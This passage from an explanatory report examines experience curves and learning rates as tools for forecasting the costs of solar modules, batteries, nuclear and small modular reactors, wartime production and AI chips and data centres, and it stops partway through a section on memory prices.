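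The table's examples of each type come from the interview. The solar learning rate comes from Sweerts and colleagues, the offshore wind rate from Meissner and Burke, and the reactor rate from a calculation using the French Court of Auditors' figures.

| Type | Description | Examples | A published or calculated learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardised | Solar modules, LED lamps | Solar modules: 23% |
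| 2 | Moderately complex, moderately customised, or both | Wind turbines, rooftop solar systems | Offshore wind: about 8% |
| 3 | Highly complex, highly customised, or both | Nuclear plants, biomass plants with carbon capture, building retrofits | French reactors: about −13% |

These rates are in the expected order, but one example per type can only illustrate the pattern, not test it. The rates also cover different things, since the French figure is for a national programme that went through several designs, while the solar figure is for a product sold worldwide.

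Solar panels appear in two rows because the answer depends on whether the product is the module alone or the whole rooftop system. The module is the same in India and Switzerland, but an installer has to fit the mounting and wiring to each roof, so only part of the system's cost is likely to fall as fast as the module's.

Lithium-ion batteries are harder to explain with this theory, because manufacturers developed different cells for electronics, power tools, electric vehicles and stationary storage. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) describes how the technology diversified while its costs fell. The variety did little harm, probably because each version still had a large market. By the early 2010s a typical battery factory could make 120 million cells a year. Adapting a cell once for a whole industry costs far less per unit than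 adapting every power plant to its site.

Companies can also reduce customisation over time. According to Malhotra, early wind turbines had many local designs, which standard platforms later replaced. Manufacturers still adapt the blade coatings for deserts or cold climates, but the core of the machine stays the same. A forecaster who rates a young technology as highly customised may be describing its early years rather than a permanent feature.

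Large plants are harder to standardise across borders. When several countries each build one or two, the builders of one plant may never learn from the others. Malhotra and Schmidt therefore recommend that governments coordinate research, demonstration plants and regulation for such technologies, while national subsidies may be enough for solar modules. They also warn modellers that a learning rate measured in one local market may overstate how fast costs will fall worldwide.

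### How solar modules became cheap

Silicon solar modules cost $29.07 per watt to make in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, broke down this 96% fall with the method that Eash-Gates and colleagues later applied to a reactor's containment building. In simplified form, their equation is

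cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × share of modules that work)

Each improvement can affect several terms. A more efficient module produces more watts from the same materials, labour and machinery, so it reduces every cost per watt. Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2%, which would have cut the cost by 47% if nothing else had changed. Its share in the table is smaller because other factors changed too.

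| Cause | Change, 1980–2012 | Share of the cost reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% to 15.2% | 23% |
| Other materials | Cheaper glass, frames, metal pastes and similar items per unit of area | 21% |
| Silicon price | $126 to $26 per kilogram | 16% |
| Silicon use | Wafer thickness down from 500 to 180 micrometres, with less waste | 14% |
| Wafer area | 90 to 243 square centimetres | 11% |
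| Factory size | 1 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 11% |
| Yield | 75% to 95% of output usable | 7% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the remaining factory costs rose. No single cause dominated, which Kavlak and colleagues think may explain why solar costs fell fairly steadily. McNerney and colleagues' model predicts a similar pattern for products whose costs are spread over many parts.

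Factory size accounted for 8% of the savings in solar module costs before 2001 and 36% between 2001 and 2012. In the model, a tenfold increase in factory size cuts factory costs per module by 46%. A solar company can therefore gain from both repetition and economies of scale by making a small product in a very large factory. A reactor builder usually gets economies of scale by making the reactor itself larger, so it builds fewer of them.

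Kavlak and colleagues also grouped the savings by the activity that produced them. They attributed 59% to public and private research and development, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning-by-doing, which they defined as small improvements from routine manufacturing. These shares depend on judgement. For example, the researchers credited thinner wafers entirely to research, although factory workers probably contributed.

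Some of the fall in solar panel costs, up to 23% by Kavlak and colleagues' estimate, came from developments outside the solar industry. Chipmakers had already learned to grow and slice silicon crystals, and for years solar companies used wafers that chipmakers had rejected. A company that invents a new kind of power plant may not have another industry's methods and materials to use.

Sales still mattered, despite the low share for routine learning, because growing markets gave companies a reason to pay for research and build larger factories. Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the cost reduction to policies that expanded the market, assuming that half the benefit of research came from private spending.

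### When solar prices rose

Solar prices did not always fall as production grew. Meissner and Burke note that costs rose with deployment between about 2001 and 2005. *Unraveling the photovoltaic technology learning curve by incorporation of input price changes* (Yu, van Sark and Alsema, 2011) points out that module prices sometimes levelled off while capacity kept increasing.

A shortage of purified silicon explains part of this interruption. Solar manufacturers had used wafers rejected by chipmakers, but these were no longer enough around 2006, when the solar industry's demand for silicon overtook the chipmakers'. Kavlak and colleagues date the shortage to 2005–2008, so it can hardly explain why the rise began in 2001. Strong demand may have contributed earlier, since governments such as Germany's and Spain's subsidised solar power generously as it expanded, and manufacturers can charge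 more when orders grow faster than production capacity.

Silicon producers responded by expanding, and by 2012 silicon was cheaper than it had been in 2001. Solar modules had also become more efficient and needed less silicon. A forecaster who fitted an experience curve only to the years of rising prices would have found negative learning just before costs fell by more than half. The product's traits would have been a better guide, because a module was still small, simple and standard.

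New silicon factories could end a silicon shortage, but no similar fix existed for a reactor that had to meet new requirements halfway through construction.

### How batteries became cheap

Ziegler and colleagues applied the same method to cylindrical lithium-ion cells of one standard size, about 18 millimetres across and 65 long. They estimate that manufacturing cost fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s, in 2018 dollars.

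The largest saving, 38%, came from storing more charge in each cell. A cell of this size held 1.7 ampere-hours in the first period and 3.1 in the second. Researchers had developed materials that stored more charge, and manufacturers fitted more of those materials into the same can by thinning the metal foils and the separator between the electrodes. Like higher efficiency in solar panels, this spread the cost of making each cell over more capacity.

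Cheaper materials for the cathode, the cell's positive electrode, contributed another 18%. Manufacturers replaced some of the cobalt with cheaper nickel, manganese or aluminium. Lower non-material costs, such as labour and equipment, contributed 14%, with a plausible range of 1% to 26%.

When the causes are grouped by activity, research and development accounts for 54% of the decline, economies of scale for 30% and learning-by-doing for only 2%. The narrow definition of learning and the high degree of automation partly explain why learning-by-doing's share is so low. More than 90% of the contribution from research came from chemistry and materials science. MIT News quotes Ziegler as saying that research remained the biggest contributor even after companies had begun selling the batteries.

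The early figures are less certain than the later ones. Cells sold for an average of $2,140 per kilowatt-hour between 1995 and 2000, more than two and a half times the estimated cost. Profit could explain some of that gap, but most of the data on materials came from near the end of the period, when cells were already cheaper. The study may therefore miss some of the earliest savings.

The parts of a battery cell depend on one another, since a new cathode has to work with the electrolyte and the other electrode. But chemists can test many combinations in small cells before a company changes its factory. A laboratory battery is also much closer in size to the product that customers buy, whereas SaskPower's pilot unit was tiny and gave too little warning of the solvent problems at Boundary Dam.

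According to *Considering Different Types of Learning in Low-Carbon Innovation Policy*, most innovation in solar power concerns the manufacturing process and most innovation in wind power concerns the product, while batteries involve both. Solar panels and batteries are both small units, which made experiments cheap, and large factories spread the benefits over millions of copies.

### From traits to forecasts

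These histories give good reasons to expect the costs of small, simple and standard products to fall faster than those of large, complex and customised ones. They do not show how much faster, or which trait matters most.

Unit size, design complexity and customisation are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Among the energy-using devices in Wilson and colleagues' data, unit cost accounts for 77% of the variation in the number of parts. An analyst who finds that the costs of large products fall slowly as more are built may be measuring the effect of complexity. Large plants also take longer to build and face more regulation, and either could slow learning by itself.

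Researchers also chose the traits already knowing that solar modules had become cheap and reactors had not. Malhotra and Schmidt developed their 2020 typology from a review of published learning rates, so its fit to those rates is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. A better test would have experts rate technologies without knowing their cost records, or rate young technologies now and check the ratings against their cost records in twenty years.

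Samples like these may also leave out failures. A small, simple product that never found a market would have no long cost record from which to calculate a learning rate, so the technologies in the sample are partly those that became cheap enough to sell.

Unit size is easy to measure, but Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledge that researchers lack a systematic and replicable way to rate complexity and customisation. Experts may rate nuclear plants as complex partly because they know how expensive the plants became. The fusion forecast depends on these kinds of ratings.

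Unit size predicts learning rates only imprecisely in Sweerts and colleagues' data. Their fitted line gives a learning rate of about 9–10% for a 1,000-megawatt plant, but technologies typically differ from the line by about 9 percentage points. A rough 95% range for the forecast therefore runs from about −8% to 27%, which includes both rising costs and learning as fast as solar's. The French rate of about −13% is outside this range. Chinese reactors are just as large and complex, but have not become more expensive.

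Considering unit size, design complexity and customisation together might narrow the range of plausible learning rates, but less than it appears, because the three traits largely provide the same information. They are more useful for ranking technologies than for choosing a learning rate. Anyone who has to choose one should at least test a wide range, including negative rates for large plants.

### Small modular reactors

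Small modular reactors could test this explanation, because their developers are trying to change the traits that seem to have made reactors expensive. They typically produce up to about 300 megawatts, and companies hope to make much of each one in a factory. Schmidt told Roberts that, in an ideal world, small modular reactors would move nuclear power from the worst corner of the grid towards the centre.

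Reducing a reactor's size from 1,200 megawatts to 300 should, by itself, make little difference to its learning rate. On Sweerts and colleagues' trend line, the rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points. A 300-megawatt reactor is still in their largest size class and has almost a million times the capacity of a solar panel.

A smaller reactor also loses economies of scale. By Healey's middle estimate for nuclear plants, each halving of size raises the cost per kilowatt by about 18%, so a 300-megawatt reactor costs about 40% more per kilowatt than a 1,200-megawatt one. Building the same total capacity takes four times as many small reactors, which gives their builders two extra doublings of experience. Assuming both sizes have the same learning rate, those doublings offset the lost economies of scale only if the rate is about 16% or higher. At 8%, the rate that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's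 estimates imply when the same firm repeats the same design, the small reactors would still cost about 19% more per kilowatt.

The case for small reactors therefore depends on simpler designs, factory production and rules that let companies sell the same model in many places. Those changes could raise the learning rate well above 8%, but shrinking a conventional reactor would not bring them about. A company also needs enough orders to keep a factory busy. If ten companies each sell a few reactors of their own design, the industry will build few copies of each, even though the units are small.

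An early test is under way in Ontario. In May 2025 the provincial government approved construction of the first of four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington and estimated the cost of all four at 20.9 billion Canadian dollars (CAD), or about CAD 17,400 per kilowatt. That total includes CAD 6.1 billion for the first reactor and CAD 1.6 billion for systems that all four will share, which leaves an average of CAD 4.4 billion for each of the other three.

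Those figures imply a learning rate of about 20%, as high as that of solar modules and batteries. If costs instead fall by 8% per doubling, the project will cost almost CAD 3 billion more than planned, even if the first reactor stays within budget. The second reactor's cost will be the first real evidence of the learning rate. It should be about CAD 4.9 billion if the rate is 20% and about CAD 5.6 billion if it is 8%.

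## Whether building more lowers costs, and how well the curves forecast

Ontario's budget for Darlington assumes that building the first reactor will make the next three cheaper. Governments bet on the same effect when they subsidised solar panels, and many energy models assume it. A fitted experience curve cannot show by itself that building more lowers costs, because costs may have fallen for reasons unrelated to production, or lower prices may have raised production.

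### Nordhaus's objection

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale (and not the Ted Nordhaus who studied reactor costs), set out the problem in algebra. In *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), he supposes that a product's output grows at a steady rate g, so that cumulative output also grows at g. Cost falls at a rate h for outside reasons, such as discoveries in other industries. It also falls by b% for each 1% growth in cumulative output, where b is the steepness of the true experience curve. If price moves in step with cost, it falls each year by

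p = h + b × g

Lower prices then attract buyers. If demand would grow at a rate z with prices unchanged, and each 1% price cut adds ε% to sales, output grows by

g = z + ε × p

An analyst who fits an experience curve sees only p and g, and estimates the steepness as p ÷ g. Solving the two equations gives

fitted b = (h + b × z) ÷ (z + ε × h)

The fitted value equals the true value only if h is zero. If h is positive, the fitted value is too high as long as ε × b is less than 1, which Nordhaus expects for most products. More data of the same kind would not separate h from b, because many combinations of the two produce the same ratio.

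In Nordhaus's example, demand grows by 4% a year on its own, a 1% price cut adds 1% to sales, and outside progress cuts costs by 1% a year. If experience has no effect, the fitted b is still 0.2, a learning rate of about 13%. If the true learning rate is 16%, the fitted one is 24%. If experience has no effect and demand grows only when prices fall, the same equation gives a fitted b of 1, a learning rate of 50% that reflects only how buyers respond to prices.

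The bias reverses when outside forces push costs up, because h is then negative. Rising wages or new safety requirements can hide real learning, as can changes in reactor design.

William Nordhaus also fitted learning curves to American data. For the whole business sector outside farming from 1948 to 2007, a curve without a time trend gave a learning rate of about 18%. When he added a time trend, which should capture progress that doesn't come from experience, the rate rose to an implausible 77%. He then fitted curves to 34 industries. Without a time trend, only four had an exponent b between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. The estimates with and without the trend were almost uncorrelated (0.009).

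This matters most in models that choose the cheapest mix of energy technologies. In these models, each extra unit partly pays for itself by making later units cheaper. If the assumed learning rates are too high, the resulting plan will include too much of the technology with the most overestimated rate, and will build it too early.

### American production in the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time, an analyst needs output that rises and falls sharply for reasons other than price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the United States made about two-thirds of the equipment produced by both sides.

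Military need influenced what the government ordered far more than cost did. In 1940 price was one of twelve criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 the War Production Board had reduced the list to three: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price still had some influence, since officials could favour the cheaper of two similar aircraft and efficient firms could hope for repeat orders.

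Output also fell when the military needed less. Ford's production of its M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per vehicle kept falling. At Boeing's B-17 factory, productivity stopped improving once the company cut production, though Lafond and colleagues report that this pattern does not hold across their data.

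They assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with the passage of time. The learning rates below are converted from their coefficients.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for a time trend | Share of the decline credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
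| Unit cost: 523 military products, early and late in the war | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices: indices for branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally. Nordhaus was therefore right that ordinary curves overstate learning, but the corrected effect of experience is still substantial. The share in the labour data may be high because most of those series are for aircraft, whose costs were falling unusually fast.

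The contract-price result is the weakest. It rests on only ten indices, some of which are totals of the others, and the researchers left out the Quartermaster Corps, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing at rising prices. When they gave each remaining branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result. They also had to estimate how much of each product firms had made before the war. Under assumptions they considered plausible, the share credited to time never exceeded about 70%.

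"Experience" in these estimates covers anything that grew with a product's cumulative output, including research on how to make it. The time trend is just as broad. In the labour data it is more than 20% a year, much faster than technology in general improves. It probably includes new machinery and better-organised supply chains, which wartime orders helped to pay for. If so, the experience share understates how much demand reduced costs.

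The difference matters when evaluating a subsidy. Suppose a cost falls to 33% of its starting level over five doublings, and half of that decline, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have happened anyway. A government that didn't pay for the extra production would still have seen the cost fall to about 57%, so the subsidy should be credited only with the further fall to 33%.

The wartime results apply best to products like those in the data, which were mostly fixed designs made in large numbers. A solar module is more like a wartime truck in this way than a reactor is. Even among the wartime products, the effect of experience varied widely. Lafond and colleagues advise checking a product's own record before subsidising it, which is difficult for technologies that have no record, such as fusion.

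### Fuel prices as a floor

Production experience can also run out of costs to reduce. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. Leaving out some detail, they calculated the cost of a kilowatt-hour as

cost = maintenance + (coal + transport) ÷ (energy in the coal × efficiency) + yearly payment for the plant ÷ yearly output

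Coal plants rapidly became more efficient over their first 80 years. The earliest turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average was above 30%. Construction costs per kilowatt fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until about 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off.

The average efficiency of American plants has stayed at 32–34% since the 1960s. The physics of the steam cycle limits typical designs to about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that by almost a third. Plants in Europe and Japan kept improving, so the American standstill was partly an economic choice, but each further gain required more expensive materials.

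The price of coal fluctuated without a long-term trend, as economic theory predicts for a traded commodity, since traders would quickly exploit any predictable fall. Once coal plants stopped becoming more efficient, the coal price set a minimum cost for their electricity. Because that minimum changes with the coal price, a plant that becomes cheaper to build also leaves its owner more exposed to the price of fuel.

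*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts fuel at roughly 40% of the total cost of coal power. If fuel costs stay constant and all other costs fall by 20% per doubling, the total is 60% of its starting level after five doublings and 46% after ten, and it can never fall below 40%. An analyst who measured only construction costs would predict 33% and 11%.

Solar panels need no fuel, but panels and batteries do contain minerals. Farmer and his collaborators examined more than a hundred minerals and found that none had changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Manufacturers can lower the minimum cost these minerals set by using less of a material or replacing it, whereas a coal plant has no substitute for coal. Solar companies have cut thinner wafers, and battery companies have replaced cobalt.

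### Testing forecasts on the past

An experience curve could be useful for forecasting, whatever causes costs to fall, if past trends usually continue. Researchers test this by "hindcasting", which means fitting a curve to the data available in some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used this method in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* to compare six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, the experience curve, gave the best forecasts. Close behind was a generalised form of Moore's law, which ignores production and assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

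Farmer and Lafond then worked out how large the errors should be. They used Moore's law because it needs only cost data, and treated each technology as a random walk with a trend. Every year the cost changes by an average percentage plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

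K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The term τ represents new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term τ² ÷ m represents error in the estimated trend, which does more damage the further ahead the forecaster extends it. The table applies the formula to a technology with a K of 0.15, about the value for solar modules. A factor of 2 means that a typical miss is double or half the forecast.

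| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 2.3 |

To check the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of data to predict up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and the model fitted well once they adjusted it for this. Costs that fell faster were also more erratic, so a rapid decline is harder to forecast precisely than a slow one.

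"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) used data up to 2013 to predict that solar modules would continue to get about 10% cheaper each year. It gave only about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. A forecast with probabilities is more useful to planners than a single predicted cost for each year, because they can see how likely an unwelcome outcome is.

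### Why production data add so little

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeats the test with experience curves (Wright's law) for 51 products. The researchers gave the curves a large advantage by supplying the true future production figures, but the forecasts were only slightly better than those from a simple time trend.

Forecasts based on cumulative production are almost identical to those based on time because cumulative production grows very smoothly. If yearly output grows by 10% on average and typically strays from that by 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative output strays by only about two percentage points. Over a few decades, the logarithm of cumulative output therefore rises in nearly a straight line with time. This smoothness also kept Nordhaus from separating the two as causes of falling costs.

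They differ when production changes pace. If growth speeds up, the experience curve becomes less certain, because the trend term in the error formula for Wright's law also depends on the square of future growth in cumulative production relative to past growth. For a forecast ten years ahead based on 20 yearly changes, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is 3.9 times the yearly shock if cumulative production keeps growing at its old pace, and 7.4 times if it grows three times as fast.

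Anyone forecasting what a boom in carbon capture would do to costs has to extrapolate from years without one. Capacity roughly doubled in the past decade, but even the low-CCS scenarios have it growing a hundredfold by 2050, which would require growth nearly three times as fast. The same problem applies to any plan to revive reactor building after a long pause. In practice, forecasters also have to guess how much companies will build.

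### Technologies missing from the data

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline. These included crude oil, maize, gas pipelines, gas-fired power plants and nuclear electricity. Nuclear electricity had the clearest cost increase, about 14% a year in their series.

They openly made this choice because they wanted to study technologies that were improving. But they could see the full record, which a real forecaster never can. In the mid-1960s, American reactors appeared to be getting cheaper, so an analyst would have had every reason to include them. A hindcast that leaves reactors out because of what happened later cannot measure the risk of mistakenly including them.

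The underlying database has the same bias. Its compilers gathered experience curves from published studies, and researchers seldom publish a curve for a product that failed. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* covers 51 products, of which about 40 are chemicals or metals and only three generate electricity, and it warns of "a strong sample bias". Farmer and Lafond found that dropping half of their technologies at random barely changed the results, but this check cannot detect the effect of technologies that were never in the data, such as the Kemper County coal gasifier, which has no cost series because nobody built a second one.

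The upper limits of the error bands are therefore too low for anyone who does not yet know whether a technology will improve. Suppose a forecaster predicts that costs will fall 10% a year for ten years, using the table's error for 33 past changes. Costs should end up above the 95% range only 2.5% of the time. But if one technology in five, the share Farmer and Lafond dropped, stops getting cheaper on the day of the forecast, that chance rises to about 11%.

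Even the technologies they kept showed a hint of this. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test it. Forecasts have also been too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both expert judgements and statistical models tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Lowering every learning rate as a precaution would have made those forecasts worse.

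### Nuclear power beside solar

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied these methods to the whole energy system. They forecast ranges of future costs for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, but not for nuclear power. Each range depended on how much the world builds. They estimated that a rapid shift to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. In a working-paper version, Way and colleagues (2021) also found that a transition led by nuclear power would be "far more expensive".

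The cost histories of solar and nuclear power justify treating them differently. Farmer and Lafond calculated that the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the cost of American nuclear electricity rose two- or threefold. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond thought even a forecast of constant nuclear costs seemed optimistic. That was fair for the United States and France, but Chinese construction costs have stayed roughly level since the early 2000s, so constant costs are a reasonable central forecast for China.

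The estimated savings from a rapid transition also depend on how much production itself lowers costs. If it drives the fall in solar panel costs, building faster brings the savings forward. If about half the decline comes from outside progress, as in the wartime data, a slower transition would get some of the same savings without the extra building. Solar power would still become cheaper either way, so outside progress weakens the argument for building quickly more than the argument for solar.

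Backtests on more than 50 technologies support the method, but most of the evidence for solar comes from its own long record. A forecaster cannot apply the resulting error band to a technology with two or three completed plants.

### A forecast that allows for failure

One way to include failures is to forecast two outcomes and give each a probability. Suppose a new technology costs 100 today. An analyst thinks there is a three-in-four chance that it will have a learning rate of 20%, and a one-in-four chance that its cost will not fall at all. After five doublings, the cost will be about 33 if learning succeeds and 100 if it fails. The average is

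0.75 × 33 + 0.25 × 100 = about 50

Allowing for failure raises the expected cost by half, from the single-curve forecast of 33 to about 50. Averaging the learning rates instead would give a rate of 15% and a cost of 44, which is too low. The costs should be averaged, because the buyer pays the full 100 each time learning fails.

The last column of the table replaces the flat outcome with a learning rate of minus 13%, as in the French reactor programme.

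| Doublings | 20% learning for certain | One-in-four chance of no learning | One-in-four chance of minus 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 85 | 88 |
| 3 | 51 | 63 | 74 |
| 5 | 33 | 50 | 71 |
| 10 | 11 | 33 | 93 |

The gap widens with time because the unsuccessful outcome makes up more and more of the average. After ten doublings, the expected cost is three times the single-curve forecast if failure means flat costs, and more than eight times if costs rise. In practice, buyers would usually abandon a technology that kept getting more expensive, so few would pay the highest costs. In the first example, the average after five doublings is 50, but neither outcome produces that cost. A company that needs the cost to fall below 60 has a 75% chance of success, which is more useful to know than the average.

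The one-in-four probability is a judgement. Unit size, design complexity and customisation can help to set it, and it should be lower for a small standard product than for a large plant. Early results should then change it, though slowly when costs are erratic. Suppose yearly shocks are as large as solar's and production doubles every two years. If the cost falls exactly along the 20% curve, the probability of no learning drops from 25% to 16% after one doubling and to about 6% after three. Solar manufacturers could complete three doublings in six years, whereas a country that has built fifty reactors would have to build 350 more.

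## Forecasting the cost of AI chips, data centres and their power

Factories make the chips and memory for AI data centres by the million, much as they make solar panels. Crews build the halls on site and connect them to power stations and the grid, which is more like building a reactor. A single experience curve for the cost of AI computing would mix the two, so a forecaster should first work out how much each contributes to the total cost.

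### What a gigawatt costs

*The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports an estimate of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had put the figure at $50–60 billion, but Bernstein thought this was based on more expensive future generations of chips.

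The table converts some of Bernstein's percentages into dollars. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computing.

| Part | Share of up-front cost | Cost per gigawatt | How companies make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion | Small standard units from very large factories |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion | Small standard units |
| Generators and turbines | about 6% | $2.1 billion | Large machines from a few factories |
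| Transformers | about 5% | $1.8 billion | Large machines, often built to order |
| Cooling | about 4% | $1.4 billion | Factory parts that crews fit on site |

Chips' share of the up-front cost understates their importance, because chips wear out or become obsolete long before buildings do. Epoch AI spreads each cost over the equipment's working life and adds a return on the money invested. Under its assumptions, $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year, and $1 billion of building costs $130 million a year. The whole data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for 60% of that. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. Forecasting the annual cost therefore requires estimating how long owners will keep using the chips, as well as the chips' price.

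### Chips: new designs made computing cheaper

Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI measured it across 24 kinds of AI chip by dividing the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them in constant dollars. From 2023 to 2025 price-performance improved by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The cost of a given amount of computing power therefore fell by about a third each year.

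Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An analyst in mid-2024 with 18 months of data would have had good reason to conclude that learning had stalled.

Most of the gain came from replacing one design with another. In Epoch's data, the H100, from Nvidia's earlier Hopper generation, delivered only 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, partly because inflation lowered its real price. The newer GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much per dollar as the H100. Epoch uses a single price for most chips for as long as they are sold, so its data would miss later discounts, but the difference between generations is too large for discounts to explain.

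New designs raised the cost of reactors. Chip buyers can keep ordering the old model if the new one is worse value, an option reactor builders often lacked.

Three years is a short record, but a comparison over roughly nine years also shows cost-effectiveness improving by 49% a year. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as powerful, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Both rates use the peak performance on the manufacturer's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach.

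They also use prices, which include a large profit. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). A chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000 at that margin and $20,000 at a margin of 50%. Strong competition could therefore cause a one-time halving of chip prices without any improvement in manufacturing. Google's TPU v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers, so some of the difference is Nvidia's profit.

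### The implied learning rate

Turning the price trend into a learning rate requires an estimate of how fast cumulative production grew. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative capacity grows at the same pace, it doubles 1.32 times a year, and

learning rate = 1 − (1 ÷ 1.49)^(1 ÷ 1.32) = about 26%

That is the rate of the long solar series. But capacity grew faster in 2023, when quarterly additions rose roughly sixfold. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of earlier Epoch research, gives average growth in total capacity of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That period fits the price data better, and using its growth figure lowers the learning rate to 21%.

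| Yearly gain in price-performance | Learning rate if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | Learning rate if it grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 21% | 16% |
| 49% | 26% | 21% |
| 66% | 32% | 25% |

William Nordhaus's objection applies to all of these rates, so none of them shows that making more chips caused the improvement. Sales of phones and personal computers first funded advances in chipmaking that would have helped AI chips even if fewer AI chips had been sold.

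The measure of experience is also partly circular. Better chips add more capacity per dollar, so an improvement in price-performance raises cumulative capacity even if spending stays the same. According to Epoch, buyers spent about $120 billion on these chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63%, while each dollar bought 91% more performance. More than half of the growth in capacity bought that year therefore came from better chips rather than extra spending. If spending never changed and chips improved by 49% a year, capacity would eventually grow by 49% a year, and the formula would give a learning rate of 50% even if no one had learned anything from production.

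The choice between a time trend and an experience curve will matter when the boom slows. Suppose growth in cumulative capacity drops from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year. An experience curve with a 26% learning rate then predicts that price-performance will improve by 19% a year, or 2.4-fold over five years. Extending the time trend of 49% a year predicts a 7.3-fold improvement over the same five years. The two forecasts of chip cost differ threefold, and forecasters should use both because the data from 2023 to 2025 cannot show which is right.

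### The rising cost of chip factories

Chip factories have become much more expensive while chips have become better value. Under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's most advanced chips, planned to spend $65 billion on three factories in Arizona. At more than $20 billion each, they would cost more to build than most nuclear reactors.

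A more expensive chip factory can still make computing cheaper. If a new factory costs twice as much as the last one but its chips provide three times the computing power, the factory cost per unit of computing power falls by a third. Larger solar factories cut costs in the same way.

Factory costs would also have to rise a lot to affect the total noticeably. Bernstein estimates that chip manufacturers such as TSMC receive about $1.1 billion of the $35 billion that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs. If they doubled their charges and everyone else's profit stayed the same in dollars, the data centre would cost about 3% more.

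The high cost of chip factories mainly affects who can supply chips. Few companies can afford to build a factory, and each one takes years to complete. TSMC makes the most advanced processors, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. When demand grows faster than these companies expected, buyers have few other suppliers, and shortages can last for years.

### Memory prices and rental rates in 2026

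AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If every component's cost were at an extreme, the share could have been from 42% to 62% in early 2024 and from 54% to 73% at the end of 2025.

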